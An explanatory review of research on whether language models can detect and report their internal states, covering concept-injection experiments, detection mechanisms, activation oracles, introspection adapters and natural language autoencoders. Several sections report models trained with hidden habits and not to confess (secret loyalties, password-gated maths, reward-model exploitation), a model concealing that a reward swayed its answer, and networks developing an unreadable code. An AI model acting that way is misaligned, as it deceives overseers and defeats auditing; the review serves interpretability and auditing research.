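Suppose the concept is bread. The researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and records the activation at one layer just before the reply begins. Repeating this with many other words and averaging the results gives a baseline that contains whatever such prompts have in common. Subtracting the baseline leaves a direction for bread:

v(bread) = activation for "bread" − average activation for other words.

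The next step is a new conversation that doesn't mention bread. In the prompt, a researcher claims to be able to place "thoughts" in the model's mind and promises to do this on half of the trials. The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. During the question and the reply, a program changes the activations at the chosen layer:

new activation = old activation + α × v(bread),

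where α is the strength of the injection. On control trials the program adds nothing.

If the injection is too weak, the model doesn't detect it, and if it is too strong, the concept dominates the reply. A strong injection of "dust" made the model write that there was a speck of dust, and still stronger injections produced garbled text. Lindsey tested 50 concepts at layers throughout each network and got the best results from Claude Opus 4.1 with injections about two-thirds of the way through the model.

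Three rates describe the result:

- the detection rate, the share of injected trials on which the model says it notices something
- the naming rate, the share of injected trials on which it also names the right concept
- the false-alarm rate, the share of control trials on which it says it notices something

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent and reported an injected thought before correctly naming it. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. None of the models released to the public gave a false alarm in 100 control trials. A model that gave false alarms 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of giving none in 100, so the true rate could be a few percent, but it is very unlikely to be near 20%.

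### Why detection has to come before the name

Steering a model towards the concept of bread makes it more likely to write "bread". If the word turns up where it doesn't belong, the model can read its own text and infer that something is wrong. For example, when Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a late layer, Claude Opus 4.1 first denied detecting anything, then wrote "amphitheaters" while describing its mental state, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer to yes. The final answer was right, but anyone could have reached it by reading the reply.

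The order matters for another reason. If a researcher asks "What are you thinking about?", the model may answer "bread" simply because the injection has made that word more likely. But the injection doesn't directly make the model more likely to say "Yes, I detect an injected thought", because bread has nothing to do with injections. For the model to give that answer, something in the network must first respond to the state being unusual.

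A model that is inclined to talk about bread might still say yes because it can then mention bread. Lindsey tested this by telling the model to talk about any concept it chose if it detected nothing. Claude Opus 4.1 could then have mentioned bread whether it said yes or no, but it succeeded on 18% of 50 trials, about as often as before.

The scoring covers only whether Claude detected the injected concept and named it. Claude's replies contained much more, such as a comparison of the injected thought to a light switched on in a dark room. Lindsey warns that the model may have made up these details. An injected concept could also affect a reply without the model reporting it. After an injection of "ocean", for example, Claude replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

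### Thoughts, text and words the model didn't choose

An injection might work by making the model hallucinate that the word was in its prompt. To test this, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept while the model read a sentence. The model then had to name the word it was thinking about or, in a separate trial, copy the sentence. Every model did both far more often than chance, and the two Opus models did best, though they did much worse without the instruction to answer immediately. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* calls the result unsurprising because middle layers are already known to contain information more abstract than the words themselves.

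In a third experiment, Lindsey asked the model to read a sentence and give the first word that came to mind, but wrote the answer, for instance "bread", on its behalf. When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually apologised and called it an accident. It accepted the word as its own more often if Lindsey had injected "bread" into the activations that came before the answer. Injecting it after the answer had no similar effect.

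When Claude accepted the word, it also made up a reason why bread had come to mind. This looks like a machine version of choice blindness, in which people defend a photograph they never chose. The model was evidently using its earlier activations to judge whether the word was its own. Those activations may not have contained an intention to say "bread", because the injection might just have made bread seem relevant to the sentence. The effect was strongest when the injection was slightly over halfway through the network. Injecting about two-thirds of the way through, at the layer that had worked best in the first two experiments, was not effective here, so models probably don't have one general mechanism for introspection.

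The last experiment tested deliberate control by telling models to write out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The activations matched the direction for aquariums more closely in the first case, but in both cases they matched it more closely than the directions for other words. Offering a reward for thinking about aquariums had much the same effect, and every model showed the basic pattern. The prompt names the word, so some trace of it would be expected anyway. Lindsey therefore tried other prompts that mentioned the word in positive and negative phrases, and found a smaller difference or none. The result shows that instructions can change a model's activations without changing the sentence it writes, but Lindsey says this may not require introspection.

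### How an injection becomes a "yes"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the detection step in Gemma 3 27B, an open model, using 500 concepts. They found two groups of features. Gate features promote the answer "no". They are most active when nothing has been injected and become less active when researchers add or subtract a concept's direction. Evidence carriers, in earlier layers, become more active as the injection gets stronger. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and different concepts activate different ones. "Granite" activates a feature for geological terms, while other carriers respond to interjections and abrupt changes of topic.

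The evidence carriers suppress the gates, which weakens the default "no" and lets the model say yes. Interventions support each part of this account:

| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Return the gates to their normal activity during an injection | Detection falls from 39.5% to 10.1% |
| Copy the gates' activity from an injected run into a normal one | The model claims a detection in up to 25.1% of trials |
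| Remove the evidence carriers' response to the injection | The main gate becomes about twice as active |

Naming the concept depends on largely different parts of the network from detecting it. To study naming separately, Macar and colleagues wrote the reply up to "The thought is about" and let the model finish it. Returning the gates to normal reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection also worked best when they injected the concept in the middle layers, while naming kept improving as they moved the injection towards the last layers.

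Before post-training, the model claimed to detect an injected thought in 42.3% of control trials and about as often when there was one, so it couldn't tell the two apart. The gates' characteristic response was also much weaker. To find out which stage of training made the difference, the researchers tested copies of another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, saved at different stages. After supervised fine-tuning, it had a high false-alarm rate. The ability to tell the trials apart appeared after direct preference optimization (DPO), in which developers show a model pairs of replies and make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The researchers then repeated the DPO stage in several ways.

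| Further training after supervised fine-tuning | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 points |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| Imitation of the better replies only | −13.5 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

The contrast between good and bad replies matters, and exposure to good replies alone isn't enough. The ability survived the removal of any one type of training data, so no particular subject matter was necessary. The researchers don't know how this training produces the gates.

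Post-training also seems to discourage models from reporting what they detect. The researchers suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts, much as they learn to refuse harmful requests. When they removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations, the detection rate at an injection strength of 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%. The rate at which the model both detected and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%, but false alarms also rose, from zero to 7.3%.

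A second intervention did better. It added a single vector, trained to make the model report injections correctly, to the activations on every trial. On 100 concepts left out of that training, the vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points and correct detection and naming by about 55, with no false alarms. The vector was the same whether or not there was an injection, so it couldn't have carried information about which trials had one. That information had to come from the rest of the network.

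### Does injection simply make "yes" more likely?

Any disturbance might make a model less sure of itself and so more likely to abandon a default "no". Lindsey checked this by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the models normally answer no. They didn't say yes more often. But counting answers can miss a change in the probabilities behind them. Call the score a network gives to "yes" minus the score it gives to "no" the gap. If those are the only two possible answers,

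P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)).

Suppose an injection raises the gap by 3 on every question. If the gap starts at −10 when the model is asked whether the Earth is flat, the chance of a "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.09%, a change too small to notice. If the gap starts at −1 when the model is asked whether it has an injected thought, the chance rises from 27% to 88%, which looks like detection even though the injection raised the gap by the same amount in both cases.

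*Introspection or entropy?*, a re-analysis of 14 open models, therefore compared the gaps directly. On average, injection moved the question about injected thoughts no further towards "yes" than it moved factual questions, but individual models differed widely in both directions. One small Qwen model moved 4.14 further on the injection question, and a larger one moved 2.83 less far. Across the models, injection tended to shrink the gap towards zero, and it even pushed some models away from "yes" on questions such as whether the Earth is round. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports a similar problem in small models, where the shifts on the two kinds of question were almost identical across 40 combinations of layer and strength (a correlation of 0.999).

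Shrinking the gap can at most make "yes" as likely as "no". That could explain a detection rate of 20%, and Lindsey's control doesn't rule it out for Claude, because that control counted answers. It can't by itself explain Gemma's 97% detection rate for the concept "trees". Macar and colleagues also took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between them in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, the model detected the injection in both directions. If detection depended on how far an injection pushed the model along a single "yes" direction, at most one of the two should have worked.

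A better test asks the model where a change was made instead of whether there was one, so a general push towards "yes" doesn't help. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses tasks in which the model has to say which of several sentences the researchers altered. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* uses a similar task with ten labelled tokens. The researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none, and the model must answer with a label or "none" in its first token. Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time. Averaged over six sets of labels, Qwen3-4B found the right position 54% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 44% and Gemma-3-12B 66%. Random directions of the same size gave results below chance, so the models weren't just finding the largest activation.

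These figures come from concepts that had already done well in a trial run, and false alarms were sometimes frequent. When the digit labels were in random order, Llama reported a change in 87% of runs that had none. But the task shows that some fairly small models can report where an injection occurred. The researchers also used it to find two groups of attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention part. One group of 32 affects whether the model reports a change, and one or two later heads help determine which position it names. When the two groups received signals from injections at different positions, the model usually named the position signalled to the later heads.

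### Detecting something without knowing what

*Introspection or entropy?* also tested whether models could identify which concept had been injected. Asked whether they detected a thought about a particular concept, such as oceans, models were no less likely to say yes when a different one, such as "masquerades", had been injected. The re-analysis treats this as evidence against introspection, but a model could have noticed that something was wrong without knowing what it was.

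Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue for that second reading in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They repeated Lindsey's first experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At each model's best layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections with no false alarms in 30 control trials, and Llama detected 31.7% with none in 50. Neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of trials at any layer.

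The models' wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". When asked just to name a word, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%, so it seems to have been falling back on a default. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Even when "apple" is excluded, the models' guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

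Three further results separate detection from naming:

- When the injection stopped before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often, but at middle and late layers it mentioned the right concept much less.
- Wrong names appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words for injections at one of the layers tested.
- Putting the injected word into the conversation beforehand improved naming more than detection.

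Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model first detects an anomaly and then guesses its content, while continued steering pushes it towards the right word. This would make the correct names much less impressive. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) shows how easily steering can produce a name when researchers write the start of the answer, including the "yes". They tested two models built partly or wholly on Mamba, an alternative to the usual attention-based design. The injected word was the most likely continuation for 49 of 101 concepts in one model and 93 of 99 in the other.

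However, wrong guesses can't show what happened when a model guessed right, and some information about the concept clearly reaches the later layers. Lederman and Mahowald claim that the detector doesn't use this information. They also found reasons to interpret the detections cautiously. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say yes when they asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when they asked about Qwen itself. Even at a layer where its own detections stood out, a strong injection led it to say it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials.

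### An injected thought or a suggested one?

A model that detects only that something is unusual may not be able to tell a change to its activations from a strange prompt. In Lindsey's design, the injected trials are also the unusual ones, so a model would be expected to give the same answers whether it was detecting the injection or just something unusual. To separate these explanations, Singh and colleagues used a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say was related to that concept.

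Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections on the original task. But they also frequently reported an injected thought when the concept had come from the prompt. That mistake is partly excusable, because the only other answer available was that nothing had happened. When the researchers added a third option, that somebody had manipulated the text, Llama performed close to chance and favoured "injected thought", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened, whatever the condition. Gemma 3 27B also passed the original test and failed the new one.

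The new test should have been easier in one respect, because the model could read the instruction about the obsession in the prompt. A person given the same transcript could have picked out the manipulated trials immediately. The models therefore failed to combine whatever they detected internally with plain evidence in the text.

Singh and colleagues conclude that a model can pass the original task through a general sensitivity to irregularity, but they don't claim to have shown that models cannot introspect. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* replies that anomaly detection can count as introspection if the report depends on an internal change and the change doesn't translate directly into the answer. People may likewise notice that their heart is racing without knowing whether coffee or fear is responsible. The reply is reasonable for the modest claim that a model can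 notice a disturbance. It doesn't support the claim that a model can tell what caused the disturbance, an ability it would need to report tampering.

### Signals that don't reach the answer

A model may still contain information about an injection even if it answers "no" when asked about it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation. They removed the injection before asking about it, so the model could use only what remained in its stored activations from that first part.

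With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document that explained how information from earlier text can reach later tokens and included the summary of Lindsey's paper. With the document, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. If the document had merely made the model more agreeable, both figures should have risen substantially.

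They also used the logit lens, which converts the activations of an intermediate layer directly into next-word probabilities. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar late drop in their two larger models. Gates like those Macar and colleagues found in Gemma might cause the drop, but nobody has tested this in Qwen.

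Some information about which concept was injected also survived. The model had to pick the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine. Answers that were always correct would carry log₂(9) = 3.17 bits of information about the concept, and answers unrelated to it would carry none. With the best prompt, the answers carried 1.66 bits. The model identified "programming" nearly every time but never identified "cats" or "bread". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept Lederman and Mahowald's objection that such results show that the injection's effects persist, not that the model recognises them.

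The effect of the prompt is also hard to explain. A vague question about whether some concept seemed especially salient worked best when the researchers paired it with meaningless filler text, reaching 84% accuracy against 50% by chance. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document that had helped Qwen reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Answers to questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted towards "yes" by up to 25.8 points in some conditions. Results from a single prompt are therefore weak evidence of what a model can detect.

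Sometimes a model's answers don't reflect the change. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the computation of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Given one altered and one unaltered run, their reports would have identified the altered one about 50.07% of the time, which is roughly chance. In the two models for which Ferrara had adjusted the strength of the changes, a linear probe on the activations distinguished altered from unaltered runs with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. One small Qwen model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but stated less confidence in it after an intervention. These results don't contradict the positive results from much larger models, but they do mean that researchers can't assume an untested model is able to report such changes.

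### Training a model to detect injections

Since the information is often present inside the model, training might teach the model to report it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models on 500 injected concepts and tested them on 121 others. None of the models gave a false alarm on unaltered inputs in the main test.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after | Correct concept named after |
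|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

The models had learned more than a list of concepts, but what they learned was still narrow. Fonseca Rivera and Africa derived new vectors for the concepts in several other ways and scaled them all to the same size. Gemma detected most of the vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as the training vectors, but its detection rate fell to 9% or less for those that pointed in a rather different direction. The training data had included random vectors for the model to reject, so it may have learned to ignore unfamiliar directions as well as to recognise familiar ones. The model could therefore fail to report tampering that used a different kind of vector.

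Noticing an injection also didn't help models resist it. When the researchers steered five trained models towards wrong answers to factual questions, the steering succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often than it had before training. Under strong steering, the untrained models often wrote nonsense, whereas the trained ones remained fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also lowered Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%, though running the model with 90% of the learned change recovered some of the loss without reducing detection. After training, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests even without steering, up from 1%.

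Training a model to report states placed in its activations produces a useful detector for a known kind of intervention. The results are less helpful as evidence that ordinary models introspect, because the training may have created the link between activations and reports that researchers were looking for.

### What this means for ordinary states

An injected concept is strong and out of place, and models may be detecting those properties. Nothing comparable happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59, so detecting anomalies would not have helped it explain which ordinary steps led to 95. Even a model that could always name an injected concept would be reporting only that the concept was active, not what it had caused.

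The experiment with the unintended word is the closest to normal use, since nobody told the model to look for injected thoughts. It suggests that models use their earlier activations when judging whether a reply was their own. But Lindsey could show this only by changing those activations, and a model judging an unaltered reply might rely more on the text.

Success was rare when the prompt didn't mention injections. When Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one, but only two of the 50 replies with an injection gave any sign that the model had noticed the concept. A user would therefore learn very little from a "yes" to that question.

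A model's denial is also poor evidence that an injected state is absent. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers injected a state associated with pain into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour and remained readable in the activations where the answer formed, and after training the model could name it without error. Without that training, the model's rate of reporting the state exceeded the rate in matched control conditions in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points. These results don't show that the model was in pain.

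To extend these results to ordinary states, researchers would need to find a state that arises without an injection and check whether the model's reports change with that state when the visible text contains no clue to it. A second copy of the model that sees only the text, as in Ferrara's design, would be a useful comparison.

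## Training models to describe internal states in words

When researchers train a model to report injected concepts, they know the right answers because they chose the concepts. Ordinary activations have no such labels, so training a model to describe them requires another source of right answers, and what the model learns depends a good deal on that source. Researchers have used the results of interventions, the text that produced the activation, a model's known training history, and a test of whether another network can reconstruct the activation from the description.

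### Learning from experiments

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* uses the results of standard interpretability methods to train an explainer model to describe a target model, which stays fixed. "Self-explanation" here means that the explainer starts as a copy of the target. Training changes the copy, so the explainer is no longer quite the same model as the target.

In one task, the explainer model had to say what kind of text activates a feature. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names". The features came from a sparse autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B, and their existing labels served as the reference answers. The researchers gave the explainer a feature's direction by inserting it in place of a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token at the input to the first layer. Another model scored the explainer's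 answers against the labels. The researchers also used a simulator, a model that uses a description to predict where in a text the direction will be active. They could then correlate its predictions with the real activity, which works even for a complete activation that has no label.

The other two tasks were to predict the results of experiments. In the patching task, the researchers copied an activation from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of", and the explainer predicted whether the target's answer would change, and to what. In the hint task, the target answered a multiple-choice question followed by a line such as "Hint: B", and the explainer predicted what would happen without the hint. The researchers had run these experiments, so they knew the answers.

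| Explainer for Qwen3-8B | Patching result exactly right | Effect of removing the hint exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 64% | 83% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 58% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 5% | 9% |

The researchers chose the questions so that the hint made a difference in about half of cases, but before training, Qwen predicted that it had in only 8.6%. Similarly, models in the cue tests rarely mention the cues that sway them. Training largely corrected Qwen's underestimate, at least for this one kind of hint.

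### Why a copy explains better

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* attributes a copy's advantage over a different model at reading activations to privileged access. A more mundane explanation is that two copies of a network store information in the same directions, so a copy can read an inserted activation directly, while a different model first has to learn to translate it. The advantage would then come from a shared representational space and have little to do with self-knowledge.

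The results for Llama-3.1-8B's features support this.

| Explainer for Llama-3.1-8B | Agreement with feature labels (out of 100) | Correlation for complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, translation starting at random | 64 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, translation trained beforehand | 74 | 0.34 |

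The earlier version explained the target about as well as the target's own copy did, which suggests that the advantage doesn't depend on being the same model. The much larger Llama did badly until the researchers gave it a layer already trained to line up its activations with the target's. The researchers suggest that the similarity between two models' activations predicts how well one can explain the other.

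One reply is that a shared space is still a form of privileged access, because an outsider lacks it and has to compensate. With 0.8% of the training features, the copy reached 71 to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24 to 66% of its own lower final scores.

A shared space for reading activations can't directly explain the copy's advantage on the hint task. The explainers in that task read only text, with no inserted activation to translate, and the copy still did better by 25 percentage points. But the copy could work out how it would answer the question without the hint and report the result, without knowing how the hint works. Binder and colleagues' models may have done the same.

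Singh and colleagues give a general reason for caution about treating a model's descriptions of its internal states as introspection. A model that classifies a film review as positive is also using its own representation of the review, and nobody calls that introspection. The distinction matters little to someone who only wants accurate descriptions of features, since a model can provide those without introspecting.

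### How much comes from the activation?

Fine-tuning an explainer makes it harder to tell what the original model could have described. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, left the language model unchanged and trained only a small adapter, which adjusts the activation before it enters the model:

f(h) = αh + b.

Here h is the activation, α is a single number and b is a fixed list of numbers. For Llama-3.1-8B, α and b together have 4,097 parameters.

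A larger adapter, trained on thousands of Wikipedia topics, identified the right topic from an activation 83% of the time with a single description, compared with 0.04% without an adapter. For a prompt about "propagating gradients back through a neural network", four of five descriptions included the word "backpropagation", which wasn't in the prompt.

The list b is the same for every activation, so it can't carry information about any particular one. Yet when Pepper and colleagues trained adapters on feature labels, b alone accounted for about 85% of the improvement in the loss (the error that training reduces). Presumably, much of what the adapter learned was how to make the model write text resembling such labels. The topic results show that the activation matters too, since a fixed list couldn't identify thousands of different topics. But a description can sound right mainly because training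 taught the model what descriptions sound like. A useful control would be to insert the wrong activation and check how convincing the description looks.

Adding parameters barely improved the adapter's performance on new features. A version with 16.8 million parameters had a loss of 0.64 on the features it was trained on and 1.74 on new ones, compared with 1.79 for the 4,097-parameter version. Like the unrestricted maps in causal abstraction, the larger adapter could do well on its training features by memorising them.

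### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer any question about a set of activations. The prompt gives the layer the activations came from, has one placeholder token for each of them, and ends with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, a program adds the activation v to the oracle's own activation h in an early layer:

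new h = h + |h| × v / |v|,

where |h| is the length of h. The added part is always as long as h itself, so activations from different sources have a similar influence.

The training data contained roughly one million questions, with the correct answers taken from the text that produced the activations. Some questions were about a system prompt, such as the tone it set for the assistant. Others were yes-or-no questions about a passage. The rest were about which tokens came just before or after the ones that produced the activations, and researchers can generate questions of this kind from any text without labels.

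An oracle could do all this by recovering the original text and answering from that, which would be no better than reading the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested it on information that wasn't in the text. They used 20 versions of a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for reading a model's internals. In another test, they fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite food, and gave the oracle only the activations from "My name is" followed by a name. The oracles for open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, up from about 5% without training, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 35%.

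When asked directly, the fine-tuned open models answered such questions correctly more than 80% of the time. The oracles therefore failed to recover most of the facts the models could state, though a model that has processed only a person's name may not yet have retrieved that person's favourite food. An oracle's failure to report a fact is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

An oracle's confident answer isn't strong evidence, because the oracles weren't trained to express uncertainty and often guess. A question can also lead an oracle to invent a particular answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built oracles for Claude Opus 4.6, rewording a question changed the scores by about 10% in either direction. Given activations from a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

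### One adapter for many models

An activation occurs at one moment, but developers often want to know about lasting habits that a model picked up in training. Models sometimes describe these habits correctly without help, but their reports can be unreliable, as with the models that kept identifying as aligned after training on insecure code. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to have known habits. One brought up tidal pools in any context, another downplayed fire risks, and others answered mathematics questions correctly only when given a password.

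They then trained a single introspection adapter, a small set of extra parameters that they could attach to any of the copies. With the adapter attached, each copy had to describe its own habit in reply to a general question, such as whether it had any unusual characteristics. If Δ stands for the changes that gave a copy its habit and A for the adapter, the loss is

loss = average of −log P(correct description | question, model + Δ + A).

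Training changed only the adapter, A. Because the questions were general, they didn't indicate which habit to report, so the adapter had to get the answer from Δ's effect on the network. A second stage, using direct preference optimization, made accurate reports more likely than inaccurate ones.

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden habits, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, that had also been trained not to confess. An AI agent investigates each model using one tool and submits ten guesses, succeeding if any is right. Agents with the introspection adapter succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internals. The lead is modest, and a developer with ten guesses about a suspect model would still have to find out which, if any, was true.

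The adapter's reports tend to identify what a model does but not how or why. Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned nine models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. The reports revealed the compliance in seven of them but never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues suggest this is because the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages, so the models had never learned to write about it.

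Another model had learned to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during training, by exploiting 52 of their supposed biases. One such bias was scoring recipes higher if they included chocolate. Over 100 questions, the model reported 16 of its 52 behaviours with the adapter and two without it. It never reported that it was trying to score well with reward models, although that was its central aim. This may be because the adapter had been trained to report one habit per model, rather than a purpose shared by many habits.

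The adapter also often describes one of the habits it was trained to report when a model has none of them, particularly with the original Llama. The results depend heavily on the mix of training models. Including the harmless role-playing models cut the rate at which the adapter reported AuditBench's misaligned traits from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because training on them biased it toward harmless answers.

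Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter brings out an ability the models already have, but they don't claim that this ability is introspection. In Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed vector at a single layer multiplied the rate of correct reports by 2.38. Because the vector was fixed, the specific information in those reports must have come from the rest of the network, as with the trained vector that helped Gemma report injected concepts.

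### From activation to text and back

Natural language autoencoders need descriptions written by another model only at the start of training. After that, a description counts as good if a second model can rebuild the activation from it. These autoencoders helped to explain why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, reads the description and produces an activation of its own. For an activation h and a description z,

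loss = average of |h − reconstruction from z|².

Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its output closer to h. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training raises the probability of those that led to better reconstructions.

The size of the loss depends on how much the activations vary, so the researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

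score = 1 − loss / average of |h − mean activation|².

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5). A reconstructor that always produced the mean would have a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 each time. If it instead produces (0.7, 0.1) for the first and (0.4, 0.8) for the second, the squared errors are 0.10 and 0.20, which average 0.15. The score is then

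1 − 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.7.

A score of 0 means the activations reconstructed from the descriptions were no more accurate than always guessing the mean, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The formula compares activations and doesn't measure whether a description is true, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the description is true.

The loss does not require the description to be in English. An unprepared verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from a late layer as input. The researchers therefore gave both models a warm start using summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read short texts and wrote what a language model might be thinking about at the point where each one broke off. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. Scores were 0.3 to 0.4 after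 the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after joint training. A penalty for drifting too far from its earlier writing style helped keep the verbalizer's descriptions readable.

In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score went up, so the two networks had evidently developed a code that no person could read. With the warm start, this doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly using their ordinary meaning.

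During the warm start, though, the verbalizer learned how to talk about a model's "thinking" from another model's guesses about it. The researchers accept that this introduces biases, which they haven't measured.

### Editing the description

If a description names something the model is using, then changing the description should show how to change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with the couplet in which Claude plans to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". At the line break, the verbalizer's description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation was full of rabbits, habits and carrots. They changed these to mice, houses and cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and subtracted one result from the other. Any error the reconstructor makes in both versions cancels out. They then steered the model with the difference, Δ, at the line break only:

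new activation = h + α × |h| × Δ / |Δ|.

With a large enough α, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending with a mouse "in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku when the researchers used the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

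The edited description contains the word "mouse", so the steering may simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but a line of code in the system prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the system prompt, it always gave an odd number. The researchers edited the description of a single token in the prompt to say that even numbers were penalised, and steered the model with the difference. Odd answers became much more common, and steering with a random vector had less effect.

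The edit only swapped reward for penalty and didn't ask for odd numbers, so it seems to have changed something the model uses to choose its answer. But the result is fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers before the edit, and the experiment apparently doesn't work through Anthropic's public interface.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this result as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the situation. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. On this reading, the activation affects the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

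### Reliable themes, unreliable details

The descriptions also contain false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description got the subject right but named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the text didn't mention. This kind of error is typical. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims in many descriptions and compare them with the original texts. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific details.

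The researchers also described the last ten tokens of each text separately and found that a claim about the final token was more likely to be true if it had appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens. This would make sense if invented details vary from one description to the next while the theme stays the same. But a verbalizer prone to a particular mistake would repeat that too, as Qwen did when it kept guessing "apple" in the concept-injection experiments.

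The reconstructor helps only a little in finding the false claims. Deleting a true claim from a description usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to determine whether a particular claim was false. With more training, the reconstructions improved, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same and the writing got worse.

All these checks concern claims about the text the model was reading. Rereading the prompt cannot confirm a claim that the model is hiding something.

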